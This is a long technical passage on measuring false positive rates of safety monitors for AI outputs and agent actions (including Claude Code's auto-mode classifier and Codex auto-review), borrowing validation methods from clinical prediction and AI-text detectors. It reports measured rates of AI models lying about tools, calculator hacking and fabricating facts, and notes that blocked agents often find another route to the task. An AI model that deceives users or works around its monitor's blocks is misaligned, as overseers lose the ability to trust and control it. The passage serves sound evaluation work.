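Researchers have also built sets of harmless requests, such as XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject, that share words or topics with harmful ones. One example is a question about how to kill a Python process. The labels are fairly reliable because the sets' makers intended the requests to be harmless, and the sets contain many of the difficult cases that a filter would remove from real traffic. But they don't show how often a monitor errs in ordinary use, because users seldom send such requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* allowed for this by accepting up to 5% added false positives on OR-Bench, ten times its limit for multi-turn WildChat conversations.

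Monitors can also wrongly flag ordinary technical questions. The same paper reports that its classifiers raise the FPR more noticeably on chemistry-related queries than on general traffic. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a quarter of graduate-level chemistry questions. If these questions made up 0.1% of benign traffic, they would add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall FPR, but a research chemist who asked them every day would lose about a quarter of the answers.

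A threshold set on general traffic does not protect scientists who make benign requests from false positives. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and fine-tuned language model classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. A laboratory that compared the monitors only on WildChat would have missed this difference.

Many of these sets are too small to measure a low FPR. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a monitor that flags none of them could still have an FPR of 1.2%. Some published scores also combine two kinds of error. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports a "wrong rate" on XSTest that adds refusals of the 250 harmless prompts to full answers to the 200 harmful ones. A model that refuses 10% of the harmless prompts and answers none of the harmful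 ones has a wrong rate of 5.6%, just over half its false refusal rate.

### Transcripts of earlier models

A monitor of AI outputs checks what a model wrote or did, so the benign data it runs on changes whenever the developer replaces the model. The new model may write longer answers or solve the same problem with different tools. A false positive rate estimated from old transcripts therefore applies to the previous model, and the rate on the new model's outputs may differ.

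Williams and colleagues tested a way to keep the old requests while replacing the old responses. They took conversations that users had with GPT-5.2 between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, cut each one off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking, acting as a grader, then labelled the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader labelled its responses in about 700,000 real conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

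| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

These are rates of misbehaviour, not false positive rates, but they show how well old traffic predicts what a new model will do. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. But among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer than that assumption in eight. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in use as predicted.

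To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer requests from its own live traffic in simulation. The model and the requests were the same, so any difference in the rate of misbehavior between the simulated and real responses had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So for chat, requests a few months old were a decent substitute for current ones, and reproducing the software and tools around the model was harder.

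Predictions from older requests were somewhat less accurate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced recent traffic with about 100,000 WildChat conversations that were two to three years old. The predicted rates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. For the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user, so they contained little agentic work. This shortage seems to have mattered more than the age of the data.

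A developer could use the same method to estimate a monitor's FPR before releasing a new model. The developer would generate the new model's responses to recent requests, have reviewers label them, and run the monitor on the benign ones. This at least tests the monitor on the new model's writing style, which is absent from old transcripts.

### New tools and longer tasks

Old requests are much harder to reuse for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. A developer also can't safely test an unreleased agent by letting it act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past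 replies from the same tools, and read-only versions of network services.

A separate model then compared real and simulated continuations of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the imitator had none of these aids. Guessing would give 50%, so that model could barely tell the two apart. The sessions still came only from employees and from cases where OpenAI had the full state of the code. They also contained only tasks that people had thought worth giving to the earlier model, so they would not include the week-long jobs people might give a better one.

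*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect hacking requests in short inputs fail to generalise to long ones. Testing the probes on an archive of short chats would not have revealed this. A developer who replaces the monitored model also has to train a new probe, because the new model produces different activations from the same text. Any old transcripts have to be run through the new model before the new probe can score them.

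The chance of at least one false block also grows with the length of a task. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of benign actions and its errors are independent, that chance is 4% in a session of 10 actions and 87% in a session of 500. A per-session rate measured on last year's short tasks is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on this year's long ones, even if the per-action rate has not changed.

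### The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code

The 0.4% in that example comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead. Reading files and editing the project's own code need no check, but other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged.

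Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The first stage alone had an FPR of 8.5%, and the two stages together had an FPR of 0.4%, or about 40 blocked actions. The test used recent sessions, not an old archive, and came months before auto mode became the default for most individual subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic does not say who judged the 10,000 actions benign. If nobody did, 0.4% is a flag rate, and some of the 40 blocks may have been correct. This is quite possible because the incidents that led Anthropic to build the classifier came from its own internal log.

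BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test using 128 constructed scenarios, which varied factors such as how risky an action was and how much it could affect. Claude Opus labelled the 253 resulting actions, and people verified its labels. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 benign actions, or 19.8%, about fifty times Anthropic's rate. The scenarios concentrate on doubtful cases, so this rate is a poor estimate for ordinary work, just as an OR-Bench score is for ordinary chat. But it suggests that the classifier errs much more often when a user's permission is ambiguous.

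The FPR in the outside test also depends heavily on the denominator. BestHub reports an FPR of 31.9% for the actions that reached the classifier, which matches 22 errors among 69 benign actions. Another 42 benign actions skipped the classifier, so it could not have blocked them, and counting them lowers the rate to 19.8%. Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 actions include any that would have skipped the classifier. If half of the 10,000 would have, the FPR on the rest would be 0.8%.

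By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more context and new rules, and had reduced its miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. The August announcement gives no new FPR. In it, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at an FPR of 0.4%, false blocks alone would affect 10% of sessions if each session sent about 26 benign actions to the classifier, so the figure could occur even if nearly all the blocks were mistakes.

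OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A second agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the coding agent's restricted workspace. It approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. The other 1% is also a flag rate, but only for the small fraction of actions that need review.

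A false block in auto mode does less harm than a false accusation does to a student, so Anthropic can tolerate an FPR that would be unacceptable in a university's AI detector. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way to do the task, and the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### The floor set by labelling errors

When reviewers supply the labels, their mistakes limit how low an FPR anyone can measure. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 items benign, but 50 of them, or 0.5%, are actually unsafe. A monitor flags 50 of the 10,000, so its measured FPR is 0.5%. Its true FPR depends on which items it flagged:

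| Unsafe items flagged, of 50 | Benign items flagged, of 9,950 | True FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50% |
| 25 | 25 | 0.25% |
| 45 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% |

The monitor in the first row misses every unsafe item and the one in the last row is perfect, yet both have the same measured FPR. Labelling a million items with the same care would not help, because the share of wrong labels would stay at 0.5%. To confirm an FPR of 0.05%, like the one Cunningham and colleagues report, reviewers would have to mislabel far fewer than one item in 2,000.

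An experiment by Anthropic suggests that people can do much worse than that. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

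This makes a user's approval a poor benign label, even though agents' logs already contain it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. Suppose that 0.5% of requests are dangerous and that users approve 86% of those, as the testers did. Then about 0.45% of the approved actions are dangerous. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that the testers approved, or 88%. A monitor that blocked the same share of the dangerous approved actions would have a measured FPR of at least 0.39%, even if it never blocked a benign action. Anthropic reported almost exactly this rate in its earlier test.

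Anthropic does not say that it used approvals as labels, and nobody knows what share of real requests is dangerous. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers may be more careful than they were. Still, anyone who labels thousands of log entries in a row probably also becomes less attentive.

Language models don't tire in this way, but they make other errors. Williams and colleagues report that their grader found extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 20,000 harmless responses would report about five per 100,000 even if the model never produced extremist content. A model that labels data for a monitor from the same family, as Claude Opus did in the outside test of auto mode, may also share the monitor's mistakes. If both mistake a harmless command for a dangerous one, the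 test counts a false positive as a correct block.

The easiest way to get below the floor is to review the flagged items again. Anthropic's test had only about 40, so reviewers could study each one alongside its full session. If they misjudged four of the 40, the estimated FPR would be off by at most 0.04 percentage points. Flagged and unflagged items should be mixed together so that reviewers aren't influenced by knowing which items the monitor flagged. Adding some items known to be unsafe, as Anthropic did with its testers, would show how often reviewers miss unsafe items.

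## Temporal validation: testing on later data, as in clinical prediction

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of dying or falling ill. Developers build these models from the records of past patients, so a hospital must check whether a model that worked on those patients still works today. A university with an AI detector faces much the same problem. Medical statisticians address it with temporal validation, in which they leave the model unchanged and test it on data from a later period than its training data.

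### Random splits, later patients and other hospitals

Many developers instead use a random split, setting aside a random share of their patients before training and testing the model on those. This can reveal that a model has memorised its training patients. But both groups come from the same years, so the test doesn't show whether the model will still work next year.

Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, ran both tests on one model. They trained it on a random 650 of 928 patients who had surgery between January 2023 and March 2024. The AUC was 0.905 on the other 278, meaning that a patient with moderate-to-severe thirst got a higher score than a patient without it 90.5% of the time. It was 0.881 on 152 patients who had surgery at the same hospital in the next five months. With so few patients, that drop could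 be due to chance. But the model's probabilities had clearly become worse, as they were too high on average and too close to 0% or 100%.

Geographic validation uses patients from another hospital or country. Prospective validation uses cases that researchers collect after planning the test, which takes longer than temporal validation on existing records. Emi and Spero's test of Pangram on held-out documents resembled a random split, and their test on the Enron emails was closer to geographic validation.

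Altman and Royston (2000), in *What Do We Mean by Validating a Prognostic Model?*, write that validating a model usually means showing that it works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data were used to develop it. They then distinguish statistical validity from clinical validity. An AI-text detector that wrongly flags exactly 1% of human essays, as its vendor promised, has something like statistical validity. It still lacks clinical validity in a class where hardly anyone uses AI, because most of its flags would be false.

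Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no test can validate a model permanently. Patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time, so a good result shows only that the model worked in the place and period tested. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before a hospital starts using it, and monitoring it afterwards.

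The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it report when data collection began and ended, how the test data differ from the training data, and the confidence intervals for their results. A detector's false positive rate (FPR) would be much easier to interpret if vendors published the same information with it.

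### Drift in the level of risk and in the weights

Prediction models can fail in two ways. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, and the AUC measures it. Calibration is how well its probabilities match what happens: of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should die. Researchers often check calibration by fitting this equation to the later patients:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × (log-odds that the model predicted)

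A perfectly calibrated model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *b* is still 1 but *a* is below 0, the level of risk has drifted and the model overestimates everyone's risk. Lowering all its predictions by the same amount on this scale corrects the error. If *b* is far from 1, the model's weights for predictors such as age and blood pressure probably no longer fit. For the thirst model, *b* was 0.58.

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, looked for both kinds of drift in 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units from 2010 to 2020. They divided the admissions by date into five equal groups, fitted a model to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The AUC on each new group was between 0.75 and 0.80, about as good as on the data used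 for fitting, and *b* stayed between 0.99 and 1.19. But in the last group the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did.

Liberski and colleagues conclude that the level drifted while the weights stayed stable, which is right for the model as a whole. But *b* is only a summary, and changes in individual weights can cancel out. In the same adjusted model, the association with death changed over the decade for 15 of 37 patient characteristics.

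A model's errors can also grow over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study that tested EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% and only 2.8% died, so its overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7. Patients had become older and treatment had improved. The AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone watching only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

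However, a detector can become miscalibrated without any change in its FPR. This happens if AI-written essays become more common while human and AI prose stay the same. The FPR doesn't change because it depends only on the scores that human essays get. We therefore can't use the clinical results to judge how much a detector's FPR has changed.

A detector's stable AUC is poor evidence that its FPR is stable. Suppose its scores for human essays follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for AI essays follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of 6. With a threshold of 3.09, it flags 0.1% of human essays. If human writing changes and raises each human essay's score by 0.5, the FPR rises to 0.48%, nearly five times as high, but the AUC falls only from 0.99999 to 0.99995.

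### A customer tests a vendor's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built the first version using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

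The university's hospital was a customer, and its researchers checked the claim. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations. Of these, 843 (about one in eight) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. The remaining 6,128 alerts were false, which gives an FPR of 17% among the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis.

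The test came several years after the training data, but it also took place at a different hospital and used a different definition of sepsis, so we can't attribute the whole result to the passage of time. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, and the Michigan researchers thought it too imprecise to be useful to doctors, though one of them said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the same model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the result depended heavily on where and how people tested it.

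Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives for some staff, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold reduces false positives for any monitor, but this model already missed two thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more at a higher threshold.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and each hospital tuned it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The FPR then ranged from 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland to 17% at Michigan, and the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's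 threshold could have had a very different error rate.

Wong and colleagues also kept the old version running in the background on the same patients. The old version's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one's was 0.82 to 0.92. Since both versions scored the same patients under the same definition of sepsis, easier patients can't explain the improvement. A university could compare two versions of a detector the same way on its old essays.

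### Ordering old texts by date

To apply the method to a detector, a tester replaces the patients with known negatives:

1. Fix the version, including the threshold and the software that extracts the text, and run every year's texts through it in one batch.
2. Take the texts from a single source, such as one university's essays, for as many years as the archive covers.
3. Calculate the FPR for each year, with its exact interval, and plot the rates in order.
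4. Check whether any trend comes from a change in the mix of texts.
5. Use the earlier years to predict the later ones, and record how large the errors are.
6. Extrapolate to the present, and state the assumption behind the extrapolation.

The extraction software belongs in the first step because it can change the detector's labels. Isley and colleagues converted the admissions essays to plain text, which left formatting marks, headers and essay prompts in some of them. Removing these changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, and 865 of those were no longer labeled AI. Some of the 865 may have been AI-written, since the essays include three admissions cycles after ChatGPT's release. Still, a school that skipped the cleaning could have a noticeably different FPR with the same detector.

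The fourth step guards against false trends. In the Polish registry, the number of intensive care units sending data fell from 29 in the first group to 15 in the last. The association with death seemed to change for 22 of 48 patient characteristics, but half of those changes were no longer statistically significant after Liberski and colleagues adjusted for each patient's unit. Similarly, a detector's FPR could seem to rise because a journal's archive contains more theology in its later years.

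Detecting a trend in a low FPR takes a lot of text. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% between two years, a tester needs about 23,500 texts from each year. It also helps to plot the share of texts above a lower threshold, because if scores rise gradually, many texts will cross that threshold before many cross the one that triggers a flag.

The detector is also newer than the texts, whereas EuroSCORE was older than nearly all the operations in the clinical study. That study therefore showed how the model's performance changed as it aged. Testing a 2026 detector on essays from 2015 to 2022 shows how its FPR depends on when people wrote, not how the detector ages. Overlap with the training data may also make the measured FPR lower for the earlier years.

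Pangram's known human text ends in 2021, so only texts from 2022 allow a true temporal validation of its performance on human writing. A researcher could test a longer period by training a detector on human text up to 2012 and AI counterparts of it, following the recipe that Emi and Spero published. Its FPR on human text from each year from 2013 to 2022, before chatbots could influence anyone's writing, would show how quickly false positives increase as the training data gets older.

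### The admissions essays, cycle by cycle

Isley and colleagues come close to this procedure because they reported flags from GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 separately for each year. The table gives the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay in the three cycles before ChatGPT. The approximate 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Cycle | GPTZero, AI with high confidence | GPTZero, AI or mixed | Pangram, AI | Pangram, AI or mixed |
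|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% (0.3–1.1) | 6.4% (5.2–7.6) | 0.2% (0.0–0.4) | 6.3% (5.1–7.5) |
| 2021 | 0.5% (0.1–0.9) | 4.7% (3.5–5.9) | 0.4% (0.0–0.8) | 7.2% (5.8–8.6) |
| 2022 | 1.4% (0.6–2.2) | 6.8% (5.0–8.6) | 0.5% (0.1–0.9) | 11.9% (9.7–14.1) |

Counting mixed verdicts as positives affects the false positive rate far more than the choice of detector does. Over the three cycles, counting them raises GPTZero's rate from 0.8% to about 6% and Pangram's from 0.3% to about 8%. GPTZero's higher figure also includes verdicts with low or medium confidence. An office that investigates every mixed verdict would have wrongly investigated one in every 12 to 17 honest applicants.

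The strict definitions produce too few flags to establish a trend. GPTZero's 1.4% in 2022 is about a dozen applicants, and excluding one of the essay questions lowers it to 0.8%.

Isley and colleagues chose the two strict definitions for their main analysis because each had an average rate below 1% on these same three cycles. Choosing a definition by its results can make those results look slightly too good. Choosing it on earlier cycles and testing it on a later one avoids this. Someone who had set a limit of 1% and chosen GPTZero's strict definition on the first two cycles would have found a rate of 1.4% in the third, although the interval includes rates below the limit.

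The fifth step shows a clear warning sign in Pangram's mixed verdicts. The 2020 rate predicts the 2021 rate well, but the first two cycles together predict about 6.7% for 2022, when the actual rate was 11.9%. The 2022 cycle is also the first after Pangram's known human text ends, so the rise is what we'd expect if the detector did worse on writing from outside its training period. But one year seems too short for applicants' style to change that much, and the return of required test scores may have changed who applied.

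Extrapolating Pangram's rate to honest applicants in 2025 gives very different answers under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Applicants wrongly flagged in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The average of the three cycles still holds | 8% |
| The 2022 rate still holds | 12% |
| The rate keeps rising in a straight line | 20% |
| The rate varies at random around a fixed average | up to 23% |
| The rate grows each year by the same factor as from 2021 to 2022 | 54% |

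The fourth row is the upper end of a 95% prediction interval for the rate in a new year. A confidence interval would be much narrower because it covers only the long-run average. The value in the last row is hard to believe, but three data points are too few to rule it out. Among 400 honest applicants, the rate in the first row would produce 32 false flags, and the rate in the third would produce about 80.

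The study's main finding does not depend on this choice, because a straight line through GPTZero's three early rates under the strict definition reaches only 2.3% in 2025, far below the 56% that GPTZero flagged that year. The assumption does matter to an applicant with a mixed verdict from Pangram, and to the office that has to decide how to respond.

A longer archive would help. If the programme had essays from every year since 2005, a tester could predict the FPR four years ahead 14 times, such as from 2005 to 2009, and measure the errors. These would give a rough idea of how much the FPR could have changed since ChatGPT's release.

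### Where the known negatives stop

Doctors learn a patient's outcome only after a delay. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) built this delay into a test of models that predict heart disease and stroke within five years. They trained on English patients whose five-year period began before 2000, waited until 2005 for the outcomes, and tested on patients from the following year. They then moved all these dates forward a year at a time. If a hospital does this, its model stays a constant few years behind its current patients.

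Waiting usually doesn't help a detector's developers learn who wrote a text. Nobody will know in 2030 who wrote an essay from 2025, unless the student kept good records or confesses. The texts that are certain to be human end in November 2022, just when the tools that might change people's writing arrived. The gap between the last of these texts and the present grows from one year at the end of 2023 to four years at the end of 2026. Testing the extrapolation on older years doesn't solve this, because no one had a chatbot then.

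For the same reason, a university cannot use the usual clinical repair, which is to re-estimate part of the model on newer data. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to 55,593 English patients diagnosed with COPD between 2004 and September 2012, then tested it on 10,907 patients from the next 27 months. The model predicted that 24% would die within five years, and 21% did. Re-estimating only the intercept, the *a* in the equation above, removed nearly all of the error. This required death records for the new patients, and a university has no equivalent records for its new essays.

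Elayan and colleagues also adjusted the model to the most recent old data, from 2010 to 2012, before testing it on the later patients. This adjustment needs no new outcomes, and it reduced the error from 3.0 percentage points to between 0.8 and 0.9. A tester can likewise set a detector's threshold on essays from 2022 alone instead of pooling all the old years. In the admissions data, the tester would then expect Pangram to wrongly flag 12% of honest applicants, not 8%. But the lung patients in the test came directly after the data used for the adjustment, while today's essays come four years after 2022.

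Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors act on a high predicted risk and save the patient, the prediction looks wrong. Detectors may affect writers similarly. Honest students who know about the detector may rewrite sentences that sound like AI, which could lower the FPR, or run their essays through a "humanising" tool, which could raise it. Essays from 2019 predate both habits, so an FPR estimated from them doesn't reflect either effect.

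Temporal validation is easier for monitors of unsafe outputs and agent actions. A reviewer can judge an agent's command from last week about as well as one from last year, so the known negatives need no cutoff date. A developer can freeze a monitor, have reviewers label a sample of actions from each later month, and plot the monthly FPR as a hospital would.

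## Prospective validation: collecting new known negatives during use

Before the first case of a prospective study arrives, the testers write a plan that fixes the monitor's version, the threshold, the number of cases and the reasons for excluding a case. They then collect cases from the stream that the monitor will judge in use. Testers working from an archive could also fix all this in advance, but they can easily look at the results first, as Isley and colleagues did before choosing their definitions of a flag.

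New cases also reflect changes since 2022 in things like topics, writing habits and file formats. But for AI-text detectors, arranging for proof of who wrote an essay changes how people write, so a tester has to accept either less certainty about authorship or essays that are less like ordinary ones.

### Archived and live data at one hospital

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh et al., 2021) compared an archive test with a prospective test of the same model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model predicts which patients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection that spreads in hospitals. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 and tested it on 25,341 stays from July 2019 to June 2020, using the hospital's research database. They then connected the frozen model to live records, where it scored patients daily during 26,864 stays from July 2020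 to June 2021. Only the researchers could see the scores.

Comparing the two years directly would mix two kinds of change. Patients and care had changed, partly because of the pandemic, and the data reached the model by a different route. The research database received records a day to a week late, after further processing, while the live feed supplied them within eight hours, when staff might still correct them. Ötles and colleagues call the first change temporal shift and the second infrastructure shift. To separate them, they later extracted the 2020–21 stays again, this time from the research database, and ran the same model on them.

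| Stays | Source of data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live records | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in time and the last two only in the route, so the total drop in AUC splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

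On these figures, the model ranked patients slightly better in the later year, but the switch to live data worsened its ranking by more than that gain. Ötles and colleagues conclude that infrastructure was the main cause of the gap. The AUC supports this only weakly, because the 95% interval for the whole gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the model may not have become worse at ranking at all. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), suggests the opposite, since nearly all of its deterioration came with the change of year.

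The live test also revealed faults that archived data could not show. The system failed to run on 10 of 356 days. In 46 hospital stays, the live and archived data gave very different scores, and 41 of those stays included many days when the system was down. The live and archived data pipelines also translated the codes for patients' locations in the hospital differently. When Ötles and colleagues replaced the live medication histories with the database's version, the AUC for the first half of the period rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

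A detector's live route can also change its flag rate. A university's archive may hold plain text, while its submission system passes on Word files and PDFs with headers, captions and reference lists. Leftovers like these changed the labels of some of the admissions essays. The university can measure the effect without knowing who wrote the essays. It runs 5,000 of this term's essays through the detector twice, once as submitted and once in the archive's format, and compares the flags. If 30 essays are flagged only as submitted, and none only in the archive's format, the live route adds 0.6 percentage points to the flag rate. The increase in the FPR could be smaller, because some of those 30 may be AI-written essays that the detector would have missed in the archive's format.

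### Silent trials

Ötles and colleagues ran what medical researchers call a silent trial, in which a model scores live cases while nobody acts on its output. This protects patients from an untested model and keeps the model's output from influencing the labels. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones are obstructed. A kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it. If the surgeons had seen the predictions, some might have operated because of them, and those predictions would then have been counted as correct. Likewise, an instructor who sees a flag may press the student until the student confesses, or read the essay more harshly.

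On a random fifth of its original images, the kidney model had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and an FPR of 31%. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney, including all 387 without an obstruction, so its FPR was 100%.

The drop in performance came mostly from the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the image-only model's AUC recovered to 0.84. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right, but adding age and side to the model barely helped.

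The FPR recovered much less and was still 74%, more than twice the original figure. Kwong and colleagues had chosen the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, but it caught 99% in the new patients, so it was now too low. They then retrained the model with the new cases included and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where the AUC was 0.92 and the FPR was 48%.

It was right to test the changed model on new patients. According to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, the experts who wrote one set of guidelines disagreed about whether researchers should modify a system during an evaluation, since this can make the results hard to interpret. For a detector's FPR, the safe rule is to restart the count after any change.

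Many silent trials skip the expensive step of checking the model's outputs against the correct answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients at that site. Without labels, a silent trial of a monitor yields only a flag rate, as Cunningham and colleagues' shadow deployment did.

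The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review from July 2026, still describes the practice as not standardised. Two related guidelines cover much of what a reader would want to know. One, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025), adapts an older checklist, STARD 2015, to AI. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, studies following the older checklist should define the test and the reference standard (the method that establishes the truth), report the timing of both, and include a diagram of how patients moved through the study. In a detector study, the diagram would show how many texts the testers collected, how many they threw out and why.

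The other guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers the next stage, when staff first see the output and can act on it. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Authors must describe who will use the system, on which patients and at what point in their care, and cite the study's protocol and registration. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* adds that the guideline covers safety and human factors, and recommends recording how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice. A university that followed the guideline would report which staff see a detector's score, whether they see it before or after grading, and how often they dismiss a flag.

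### Witnessed writing

To be sure that a recent essay was written by a human, someone has to watch the author write it or record the writing process. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called AITDNA by having 99 people write in an editor that logs every insertion and deletion. In a session of about 90 minutes, each person wrote one text alone and three with the help of a language model. The researchers collected 452 texts and discarded any in which the writer had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere. That left 362, of which 95 were written without AI.

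Dycke and colleagues report document-level FPRs of 11.5% for GPTZero and 15.5% for Pangram, but these rates cover more than the 95 texts written without AI. The study counts a document as human if AI supplied less than half of its words, and as flagged if the detector calls it anything other than human. The published scores imply that 148 documents counted as human, so 53 of them were partly AI-written. GPTZero flagged 17 of the 148 and Pangram flagged 23. All of those flags could have been on the 53 mixed documents, in which case neither detector flagged any unaided writing. The data are public, so anyone could run a detector on the 95 texts alone, although even zero flags would be consistent with an FPR of 3.1%.

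Keystroke timing might catch a retyped chatbot answer, which a log of pastes would miss. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes logs that capture bursts of typing, corrected typos and edits to words, and cites work in which such patterns reliably separated copying from drafting. The patterns are also fairly stable across one person's essays, so they could help confirm that the enrolled student did the typing. But a keystroke check may mistake a fluent writer who plans each sentence before typing it for a copyist. If the check discards such writers, and the detector tends to flag their smooth prose, the measured FPR will be too low.

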